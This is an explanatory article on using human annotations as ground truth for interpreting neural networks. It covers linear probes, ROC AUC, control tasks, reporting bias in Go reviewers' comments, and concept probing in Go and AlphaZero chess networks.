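# Human Annotations as Ground Truth for Interpreting Machine Learning Models

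## What it means to check a model against human annotations

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. This is difficult because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody can read their meaning directly.

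A researcher who claims that part of a network represents horses, grammar, or a threat in a board game needs something to check the claim against. This is the reference, and researchers call it "ground truth" when they take it to be correct. Very often the reference consists of annotations that people wrote, such as comments on moves, object labels on photographs, or true-or-false marks on sentences. How strongly annotations can support the claim depends on exactly what the check compares.

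### Activations, probes and ROC AUC

A network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Single activations rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers look for a concept (a property of inputs that a person can name or define) in the whole list. A running example is "atari" in the board game Go, a threat to capture stones on the next move.

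The usual tool is a probe. Researchers collect inputs with labels for the concept, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the label from those activations alone. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights (one per activation) and b a learned constant. For a yes-or-no label, g turns the sum into a probability. The weights also pick out a direction in the space of activations, the concept activation vector: the further an input lies along it, the higher the probe's score.

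A probe's ROC AUC is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Researchers compute it on examples that they kept out of the probe's training. Suppose a Go network had a layer with only two activations, and training gave the probe the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0. Reviewers mentioned atari in their comments on positions A and B, so these are the positive examples. Position A has activations 0.9 and 0.2, so its score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6. Position B has activations 0.4 and 0.3, so its score is 0.5. Three positions whose comments do not mention atari score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4. There are six ways to pair a positive example with a negative one, and the probe scores the positive example higher in every pair except B and the position that scores 0.9. Its ROC AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

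*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used ROC AUC to score probes for Go terms in reviewers' comments. Plain accuracy would mislead when a term is rare. If reviewers mention atari in two comments out of a hundred, a probe that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, but its ROC AUC is 0.5, which is chance level.

### Fact, annotation, encoding and use

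Concluding from a score of 0.83 that the network represents atari combines four separate matters: the fact (whether the board contains an atari), the annotation (whether the reviewer wrote the word), the encoding (what information the activations carry) and the use (what the network draws on when it picks a move). A probe measures only how well the encoding predicts the annotation. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between activations and a property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate uses the label as the property, so anything a researcher says about the fact or the use is an inference.

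Noise enters between fact and annotation. The harmless variety has a strict definition: *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) requires that each annotator's mistakes be independent of the others' and that the content of a text influence the label only through the true answer. Under a similar condition the damage to a probe's score follows from a short calculation. Let p₁ be the share of positions with a mention that really contain the concept, and p₀ the share of positions without a mention that contain it anyway. If the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score once the fact is fixed, then

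AUC against the comments = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀) × (AUC against the facts − 0.5).

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.3, a probe that ranks the positions perfectly by the facts scores 0.80 against the comments. This kind of noise makes a network look worse than it is, so a network with a middling score may still encode the facts very well.

Commentary doesn't meet this condition, though. Tomlin and colleagues observe that reviewers leave common patterns unmentioned because everyone can see them, and mention things that never happened in the game. Because the omissions are systematic, a probe may learn to predict when an atari is worth mentioning rather than when one is present, and still score respectably. Even much cleaner labelling leaves some disagreement. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) probed language models for whether their reasoning would succeed. For the study, master's students judged answers to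 mathematics problems using a reference answer, and their labels agreed with those of a language model, GPT-4o mini, in 90.9% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Vocabulary mismatch arises earlier, when someone chooses which facts to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing can only find concepts that researchers were already looking for and could define well enough to label. It also gives reasons to expect that a network's own distinctions will sometimes be strange. Image models rely more on texture than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide where a person would use its shape. A small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock) solved it with a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.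 Labels marking where a person would carry a digit could not have revealed it. A network's distinction may also be close to the human one without matching it exactly. The probe's score then drops a little, and ROC AUC alone is not enough to distinguish this from noise.

Correlated features make the measured link between annotation and encoding less reliable, because anything that tends to occur with the concept helps the probe predict the label. For example, common and rare words are distributed differently across parts of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs can use word frequency. Better labels do not solve this problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a set-up designed to be as favourable as possible to learning the concept alone, and the trained probe still gave weight to other features. The direction w may therefore represent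 a mixture of the concept and other features.

Even when the labels and vocabulary are sound, a probe does not test whether a model uses the information it encodes. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference between encoding and use with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink available where it was printed, but a person who steers by it behaves in ways that depend only on the streets. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Probing provides evidence about the first condition.

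A network can also carry information that it does not use. Belinkov reports an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the activations. To establish that a network uses a property, researchers change an input or an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues accept that a dependable correlation may be enough for an alarm that only has to flag a dangerous state.

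### The case for annotations

Researchers use annotations despite the three objections and the untested last step, mostly because the alternatives cover few concepts. A programmer can write a rule that finds four stones of one colour in a row, but nobody has a satisfactory rule for *sente*, roughly the initiative in a game of Go, or for "influence". Tomlin and colleagues did not try to write one. Players still use both words productively and teach them to beginners. For a concept like that, competent people's usage is the best reference available, and arguably the concept consists of that usage.

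A cleaner reference exists for artificial cases. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, so they know the correct explanation in advance. Sharkey and colleagues list several benchmarks built this way. Ordinary trained networks come with no known correct explanation. Researchers can use the compiled models to test whether a method works in principle, but not to learn what a particular Go program or language model has learned.

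Annotations are also available in large numbers. The Go study drew on 458,182 comments that volunteers had already written for other players. Building a dataset for a concept nobody has yet labelled can take a great deal of work, so this advantage is mainly limited to fields where people routinely write things down.

Existing comments are also useful because their writers did not have the model in mind. The service that hosted the Go reviews closed in 2016, and the reviewers were trying to help people play better, so they could not have adjusted their wording to fit what a later network computed. When activations predict such words well above chance, that is evidence that the two share some structure, even if they are only correlated. This only partly protects against bias, because the researcher still chooses which words to test.

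Finally, methods that start without labels still rely on human vocabulary. The main alternative to probing is reverse engineering, in which researchers first split a network into components and then work out what each one does. They have to describe what they find in terms readers understand, so annotation comes at the end of the work instead of the beginning, and it raises the same questions about noise and fit.

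### Control tasks and selectivity

Even when the labels are good, a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. A large enough classifier, with enough examples, can learn almost any labelling from activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, and most later practice is based on their experiment.

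They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that turns each word of a sentence into activations that depend on the surrounding words. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, using the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a large annotated corpus of English. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with common tags more likely, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

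| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned nonsense labels with 92.8% accuracy, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, a standard guard against overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not help the 1,000-unit probe, whose selectivity fell slightly to 4.1. The linear probe also memorised nonsense labels, with 71.2% accuracy.

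The two probes made different errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the Treebank's annotators tagged "Systems" as a singular proper noun, but the larger probe often labeled such words plural. The linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe created its own distinction by combining the final "s" with the signs of a proper name. If they are right, this is an example of a correlated feature.

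Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network built on the same word vectors. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. This suggests that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity.

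This is the main reason for preferring low-capacity probes. A probe with little room to memorise or compute can succeed only if the concept is more or less ready-made in the activations, so its success is better evidence about the model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue instead that if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, the most powerful probe gives the best estimate. That seems correct, but researchers who probe a network usually want to know what information is easy to read from its activations, since the raw input already contains the information that any layer computes from it. Simple probes can miss things, however. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% against 89.0% for the simpler one, so a simple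 probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid an all-or-nothing choice by measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who has the activations, which penalises a probe for its complexity as well as its mistakes.

Control tasks also have faults. Pimentel and colleagues object that a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best way to solve the task is therefore to memorise the tags, which makes it hardly resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, although it had appeared least able to learn a task by itself in other tests. That result casts doubt on the assumption that control accuracy comes entirely from the probe. Assigning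 a random tag to each word works for properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea to whole sentences. Comments on board positions raise the same problem.

Researchers now adapt the control to the correlated feature they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state, taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, will work when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outscored this control by an average of 0.284 in ROC AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than position. Such a control rules out only the feature it was designed around, and the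 probes could still rely on a correlated feature that nobody considered.

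## Go: reviewers' comments as labels for what a network represents

Go reviewers choose what to write about, so their comments reflect their judgement as well as the position on the board. Tomlin and colleagues studied Go programs using two sets of labels, one from reviewers' comments and one from rules applied directly to the board. Three concepts appear in both sets, so we can see how much a probe's score depends on the kind of label.

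In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, each trying to control more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. An atari is a move that leaves a group with one liberty.

### Turning comments into labels

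The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a website through which volunteers reviewed games by weaker players. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 reviewed games and kept the 9,524 played on full-size boards. These games have 458,182 comments, about 48 per game, with a median length of 14 words. Many reviewers also attached sequences of moves that nobody played, but the researchers used only positions from the actual games.

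To turn each comment into labels, they picked the 30 terms from an online Go glossary that occurred most often in the comments. A comment is labeled "yes" for a term if it contains the word and "no" otherwise, so "this is atari" and "there was no atari" get the same label. The most common terms appear in more than 15,000 comments, or over 3% of the total.

The researchers also chose 60 control words that they expected no Go concept to help predict. Half are the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the", "white" and "move". The other half match the Go terms in frequency and include "save", "three" and "opponents". The control words serve a similar purpose to the meaningless labels in a control task, although a real word in a comment always has some meaning.

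The second set of labels covers four patterns:

- A wall is a connected row or column of four or more stones of one colour.
- An eye is an empty region that stones of one colour surround completely. The rule misses eyes that still have dead enemy stones inside them.
- A cut is a move that stops the opponent from joining two separate groups on the next turn. The rule requires at least two liberties, so that it doesn't mark moves the opponent could capture at once.
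- A ladder is a capturing race that can run across the whole board. Players can usually see who would win it and rarely play it out, so the rule marks moves that would start or continue one. Such a move extends a group with one liberty so that it has exactly two.

"Cut", "eye" and "wall" are also among the 30 keywords. "Ladder" is only a pattern.

Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. The first learned by imitation from 228,000 games and reached a rating of 1 kyu, a solid amateur level, on a public Go server. Its input gives each stone's colour and number of liberties, and information about ko, a situation in which players could recapture forever if the rules didn't prevent it. The second is ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Its input includes some recent moves but no liberty counts.

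For each label, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on every layer of each network and on the raw board. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Each label's score is its average ROC AUC across the ten tests at whichever layer did best. Choosing the best layer slightly inflates every label's score, because with many layers one of them will do well by luck, but the control words' scores are inflated in the same way.

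### What the probes predicted

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵) but far harder to predict than the patterns. They averaged 0.68 in the imitation network and 0.70 in the self-play network, while the patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Self-play network | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 | attack on a stone approaching a corner |
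| joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 | standard local sequence |
| fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 | the opening |
| ko | 0.80 | 0.86 | repeating capture |
| wall | 0.70 | 0.74 | solid line of stones |
| atari | 0.69 | 0.73 | group down to one liberty |
| eye | 0.67 | 0.73 | enclosed empty region |
| cut | 0.64 | 0.65 | keeping two groups apart |
| sente | 0.63 | 0.66 | initiative |
| force | 0.58 | 0.58 | demanding an immediate reply |
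| up | 0.56 | 0.58 | towards the centre |
| opponents (control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 | – |

Some of the scores are low because "up" and "force" have everyday meanings as well as Go meanings, and the word count does not separate them. The probe for "up" therefore has to find something common to every board on which a reviewer wrote the word, whatever the reviewer meant by it.

The two networks differ in training, architecture, input and playing strength, yet their scores for the words have a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that both networks learned much the same concepts. It could also mean that the scores mostly reflect the labels, because no network will predict a word well if reviewers use it loosely.

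However, "ko", "eye", "atari" and "overplay" score noticeably higher in the self-play network. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that some of these gaps arise because the two programs receive information about ko and liberties in different forms. They cannot explain the gap for "overplay" that way and mention playing strength as a possible cause.

Ladders had by far the lowest probe scores of the four patterns. They are a known weakness of Go programs, and the researchers report anecdotally that their imitation network often misplayed them. The self-play network's ladder scores were higher. These scores, which come from the rule-based labels, are a small sign that probe scores can reflect a network's abilities.

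### What random mislabelling would do to the score

Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between keywords and patterns to noise in the comments. We can calculate how much noise that would require.

Let A be the probe's AUC against the facts on the board. Among the positions whose comments mention a concept, let a be the share that do not contain it. Among the positions whose comments do not mention it, let b be the share that do. Now draw one position with a mention and one without. There are four possibilities:

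1. Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The probe puts the pair in the labelled order with probability A.
2. Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The true order is the reverse, so the probe agrees with the labels with probability 1 − A.
3. Both positions contain the concept, with probability (1 − a)b. The probe has nothing to go on and agrees half the time.
4. Neither position contains it, with probability a(1 − b). Again the probe agrees half the time.

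Adding these up, and cancelling the terms in ab, gives

observed AUC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the same relation, with a = 1 − p₁ and b = p₀. The result also requires the probe to respond the same way, on average, to ataris that the reviewer left out and to those that the reviewer mentioned.

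Suppose the probes for keywords would score 0.96 with perfect labels, as the probes for patterns did in the imitation network. For the observed score to be 0.68,

0.68 = 0.96 − 0.46 × (a + b), so a + b = 0.28/0.46 ≈ 0.61.

The same calculation for the self-play network, whose score falls from 0.98 to 0.70, gives about 0.58. Error rates this large could arise simply because reviewers leave many eyes unmentioned. In an invented set of 1,000 positions, 600 contain an eye. Reviewers mention eyes on 30 of those 600 boards and on 4 of the 400 boards without one. Of the 34 positions with a mention, 4 are wrong, so a is 0.12. Of the 966 without a mention, 570 contain an eye, so b is 0.59. A probe with a true AUC of 0.96 would score only 0.63 against these comments, even though the reviewers made almost no false statements. Nearly all the errors come from boards with eyes that the reviewers had no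 reason to point out.

When mentions are rare, b is close to the share of all boards that contain the concept. The formula therefore predicts lower scores for common concepts than for rare ones, given equally good probes. This may partly explain why "pincer" scores so much higher than "eye" or "cut".

The two averages cover different concepts, which complicates the comparison. The 0.68 includes "sente", "shape" and "influence", for which no rule exists, and a network might represent those less clearly than it represents walls. "Cut", "eye" and "wall" appear in both sets, which allows a limited comparison. As keywords, they average 0.67 in the imitation network and 0.71 in the self-play network, almost the same as all 30 terms. As patterns, they must average more than 0.96 and 0.98, since ladders lower those figures. So for these three words, the choice of concepts cannot explain most of the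 gap.

It could still come partly from a difference in meaning. The rules for cuts and ladders pick out single points on the board, while a comment applies to the whole position. A reviewer who writes "cut" may be recommending one, warning about one or describing one from five moves earlier. The reviewer isn't wrong in any of these cases, but it is a mistake to treat the word as a statement about the current board.

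### Why reviewers mention some things and leave out others

Tomlin and colleagues name two kinds of noise, mentions of things that never happened and silence about obvious things, and both follow from the purpose of a review. The first kind appears in one of their examples, where the reviewer criticises White's move as bad shape and names a better one that would have left Black no sente moves. The word "sente" here describes a board that never existed. Leaving out the unplayed variations does not remove such cases, because reviewers also discuss alternatives when they comment on moves the players made.

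The guidelines of the Go Teaching Ladder make the second kind almost inevitable. They tell players that a reviewer can point out their mistakes, and advise them to submit serious, close games with fights they did not understand, rather than quick games or easy wins. The reviewers therefore wrote about selected games, and had most reason to comment where something had gone wrong. A reviewer who spent several hours on a game was unlikely to list every wall in it.

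Chess commentary looks similar. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) sorted comments from an online forum by subject. About 31% of the sentences described the move itself, another 31% discussed plans or reasons, and 30% were general remarks, including jokes and emotional outbursts. A sentence could belong to more than one category, and an imperfect classifier did most of the sorting. They also note that several descriptions of one move can be true. For example, a pawn move may also block a check, and the commentator will normally mention the check.

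In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015), Misra, Zitnick and colleagues studied this habit in photograph captions, distinguishing what is in an image from what is worth saying about it. People mention that a scooter is yellow but rarely that a banana is. In a large set of captioned photographs, the most frequently omitted object appeared in captions only about half as often as in the images. The paper argues that a classifier trained on such captions imitates the annotators' reporting habits.

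Reviewers' tendency to mention subtle ataris and omit obvious ones differs from random noise because a probe can learn it. Suppose that of 100 boards, 30 contain an obvious atari, 10 a subtle one and 60 none, and that reviewers mention only 8 of the subtle ataris. A probe that detects ataris perfectly gives the same high score to the 8 boards with a mention and the 32 with an unmentioned atari. Counting ties as half, its AUC against the comments is (60 + 16)/92, or 0.83. A second probe that responds only to subtle ataris scores (90 + 1)/92, or 0.99. Training fits a probe to the labels, so it would favour the second probe, even though that probe misses three quarters of the ataris.

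In this example, a is 0 and b is 32/92, so the formula for random mislabelling gives a ceiling of 0.83. A probe that beats the ceiling must be using the pattern of omissions. Researchers could run that check on real data for "cut", "eye" and "wall", because they can work out a and b from the rules. Tomlin and colleagues do not report either share.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a result for a broad class of label noise that varies with the example. Given enough data, a method that learns to rank well by the noisy labels will also rank well by the true ones. The noise in Go comments probably does not belong to that class, because reviewers leave out the clearest cases most often, which can push an obvious atari below a doubtful one in the ranking.

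More comments of the same kind would not help either. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined image captions in collections of up to billions of examples and found that spatial relations, counts and negations were rare at every size. But when annotators described the same photographs under two more recent sets of instructions, they mentioned two to three times as many spatial relations and counts as under the older set. The equivalent for Go would be to ask strong players directly whether each board contains an atari, or who has sente. This would mean collecting new labels instead of using existing comments, but players would give an answer even where a reviewer would not have mentioned the feature.

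Another option is to model the silence. Misra and colleagues trained a classifier in two parts, one for whether a thing is present and one for whether a person would mention it. The predicted chance of a mention combines the two:

P(mention) = P(present) × P(mention if present) + P(absent) × P(mention if absent).

Both parts learned from captions alone, without clean labels. A Go study could do the same with reviewers' comments and use the rule-based patterns to check whether the "present" part correctly detects walls and eyes.

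### Do the later layers hold the reviewers' concepts?

Tomlin and colleagues also tested which layers of each network were best for predicting each label. In both networks, the patterns were easiest to predict from early layers. Most keywords were easiest to predict from the middle or later layers, and in the self-play network they became harder to predict again at the end. The researchers conclude that comments describe high-level patterns that rules cannot easily capture, and that the networks form similar abstractions.

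The control word "opponents" complicates this conclusion. It should be hard to predict, but it scored 0.85 in the imitation network, where only "pincer" and "joseki" scored higher, and 0.89 in the self-play network, where only "pincer" did. Tomlin and colleagues think it is probably correlated with certain Go concepts. This is reasonable, but the Go terms could also be predictable because they correlate with other concepts, and nobody would conclude from 0.89 that the network represents "opponents". The control words show that Go terms are easier to predict as a group, but not that a network represents any particular term.

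The stage of the game may account for some of the highest scores, though the study did not test this. "Pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki" belong mainly to the opening, which a probe can recognize by the small number of stones on the board. If comments were spread evenly over a 200-move game and every mention of "fuseki" fell in the first 30 moves, a probe that only ranked emptier boards higher would have an AUC of about 0.93, above the 0.85 and 0.84 that the real probes achieved. A suitable control would shuffle the labels among boards with the same number of stones and measure how much of the score remains.

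The stage of the game alone does not explain the late peaks, since a linear probe can count stones on the raw board. Keywords were also significantly easier to predict from the imitation network than from a network with the same architecture and random weights (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), which suggests that the trained layers add something. If the raw board was among the candidate layers for both networks, as the description of the method implies, this advantage has to come from what training did to the layers above it. However, the size of the advantage is unknown, because Tomlin and colleagues give no scores for the untrained network and a tiny difference that appears for nearly every word would also produce a very small p-value.

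The words "cut", "eye" and "wall" could again help answer part of the question. Their rules are easy to compute, and probes for the patterns do best in early layers. If probes for the same words in comments do best in late layers, the reason would have to be when people mention the patterns, not how abstract they are. One possible explanation is that late layers predict relevance. A reviewer is more likely to mention an atari when it matters for the next move, and information about the next move should be easiest to read near the network's output. Tomlin and colleagues plot both kinds of label layer by layer but do not compare the peaks for these three words.

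Human strategic concepts do not always appear late in a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a chess network for six strategic ideas, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. The labels came from positions that experts had selected to illustrate each idea. Accuracy was highest in early layers, at up to about 85%, and fell to between 50% and 65% at layer 15 of 18. This does not contradict the Go study, which used a different game and network. It may also matter that the chess experts were labelling positions, while the Go reviewers were deciding what to tell a student.

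The claim that rules cannot express such concepts has also become weaker since 2022. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write board concepts as short programs and kept those that held more often in winning positions than in losing ones. They obtained 192 for chess, including one that tests whether the opponent has a badly placed bishop or knight, and the method also worked for Go. Writing rules therefore takes much less work than it did. But a rule can hold more often in winning positions without matching what players mean by "sente", so somebody would still have to compare it with how players use the word.

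Tomlin and colleagues do not say whether they kept each game's positions together when they divided the data into ten folds. Each game has about 48 comments, so neighbouring positions differ by a few stones. They also share a reviewer and often a subject, such as a ko fight that lasts for twenty moves. If a game's positions are scattered at random over the folds, a typical test position has about 42 others from the same game in the training data, and a probe can score well by recognising the game. The study's code, which AndreHe02 published as *go-probe*, begins by converting the games into a list of board–comment pairs, and the instructions do not mention grouping by game. Cutting that list into ten consecutive blocks would keep nearly every game whole, while shuffling it first would scatter the positions. Scattering could change the results for "ko" and "opponents" a good deal but hardly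 affect those for "the".

### Moving a single stone

None of these checks involves changing the board to see whether the answer also changes. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) did this in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, using a language model trained partly on the same Go comments.

Chen and colleagues started from LoGos-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. From the Go Teaching Ladder games they built 9,398 examples, each with the moves so far, the board written out as numbers, a candidate move and the reviewer's comment on it. A rule-based program labeled each candidate move with one of five terms: stretch, hane, tiger's mouth, atari or connect. Atari took priority if several applied. KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning. They then trained the model to produce the term, the winning chance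 and the comment together.

The main test uses 1,000 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one stone. On the first board, a move A puts a group in atari. On the second, the relocated stone gives the group an extra liberty, so A does not. The model gets a pair right if it classifies A as an atari on the first board only.

| First board (A is atari) | Second board (A is not atari) | Share of pairs (%) |
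|---|---|---|
| "atari" | "atari" | 58.1 |
| "atari" | another term | 14.6 |
| another term | "atari" | 1.5 |
| another term | another term | 25.8 |

The model got both boards right in only 14.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each board. It did worse than chance because it gave the same kind of answer on both boards in 83.9% of pairs, and so hardly reacted to the stone that mattered. Its results on the first boards alone look much better, since it recognised 72.7% of the ataris there. It also correctly rejected a move B elsewhere, which was never an atari, on both boards in 91.8% of pairs.

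Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to recognise groups that are short of liberties without reliably working out whether exactly one is left. On ordinary boards, a group with few liberties is often in atari or about to be, so a model relying on this correlated feature could still do well in a test on them. Accuracy also fell as the threatened group grew, from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more. The researchers think the model may struggle to follow large connected groups and count their liberties.

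The training labels might have contributed. The program that added the terms compares the area around a move with fixed patterns of stones. If it found ataris this way, it would have had difficulty with large or irregular groups, whose last liberty can be far from the move. Chen and colleagues do not report how accurate these labels were.

Wrong terms were associated with bad judgements. On the second boards, A is a poor move, and KataGo gives it an average winning chance of 4.6%, against 48.6% for B. The researchers counted a preference as clear when the model put one move above 50% and the other below. When the model had mistakenly called A an atari, 90.8% of its clear preferences were for A, compared with 50.0% when it had chosen another term. Clear preferences were rare, so these percentages come from only about 65 and 22 boards, respectively. The experiment also doesn't show whether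 the wrong term caused the preference or something else about the position caused both.

The networks in the earlier study may still represent atari despite these results. Chen and colleagues tested a language model's written answers, not what a probe could read from its activations, and a model may encode a distinction that it fails to use in its answers. The earlier study's imitation network also had an advantage over the language model because its input included liberty counts. But the paired boards would work equally well for testing a probe. If a probe trained on comments gave both boards of a pair the same score for atari, the capture threat itself would contribute little to the probe's AUC of 0.69 or 0.73.

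The experiment also does not show whether the comments helped or did harm. Chen and colleagues tested one model, trained in one way, and did not compare it with versions trained on only the terms or only the comments. The errors could therefore come from the original model, the rule-based labels, the reviewers' choice of what to mention or the training settings.

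## Chess and Hex: concepts written as rules instead of taken from comments

Most of the trouble with the Go comments came from what reviewers left out. A program that checks the board for a pattern labels every position, and it gives identical positions the same label. In the Go study, patterns defined this way were also far easier to predict than reviewers' words. Studies of chess and Hex have relied on programs for almost all their labels. This removes reviewers' omissions as a source of error, but someone has to define each concept exactly.

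### Chess concepts as functions of a position

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues investigated whether the network had learned to represent concepts that human players use in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They included an extra control in the journal version, published under the same title in 2022.

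A concept here is any function that takes a position and returns a number. The "bishop pair" function, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. Other functions count something or return a score.

They took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. These functions are variants of 13 terms, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, computed for each side and for different phases of the game. The researchers chose this version because a book had already compared its play with AlphaZero's. They wrote another 116 functions, mostly for more specific concepts, such as forks, pins, pawn structure and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

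The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions to train each numerical probe and 30,000 to test it. This averages one training position per game, so a probe has little chance to score well by recognising the game, which was a real possibility in the Go study. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing is right half the time.

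### Sparse probes across AlphaZero's training

The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations (256 for every square of the board). A probe with that many weights could easily overfit 100,000 examples. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose the weights that minimise

average of (w·h + b − c)² + λ × (sum of |wᵢ| + |b|)

where c is the value of the concept and λ sets the size of a penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations.

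They scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to those of a predictor that always gives the average. At an r² of 0.75, the probe's squared errors are a quarter of that predictor's, so its typical error is about half the concept's standard deviation. They repeated this at every layer of copies of the network saved during a million training steps.

As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers instead of the concept. The journal version also compares the results with those from a network with random weights. No probe could predict the random numbers, so the scores for real concepts do not come from probes fitting arbitrary targets.

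Stockfish's total score was almost impossible to predict early in training. From 64,000 steps, predictions of it after ten layers had an r² above 0.75. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. So a network that had never seen human play came to contain most of the information in a score designed by people.

Some independent evidence supports this timeline. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, compared versions of AlphaZero by looking at games between them before he saw the other results. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely, that the one at 32,000 valued them soundly, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. The researchers had separately used Stockfish's concepts to predict the network's expected result. In that analysis, material became important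 early in training, and king safety counted for much more only from 32,000 steps.

In well-trained networks, however, r² for threats and for imbalance (a score for the mix of piece types on each side) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use this information in early layers and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing to predicting the expected result, which may help explain its decline. Lomasov and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in later layers with positions chosen by experts, so the decline is not unique to Stockfish's formulas.

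Threats also became harder to predict late in training, after becoming easier at first. If Stockfish's formula were correct, one would expect a stronger player to agree with it more. AlphaZero may have come to assess threats in its own way, but a change in how it encodes them would also make them harder for a linear probe to predict.

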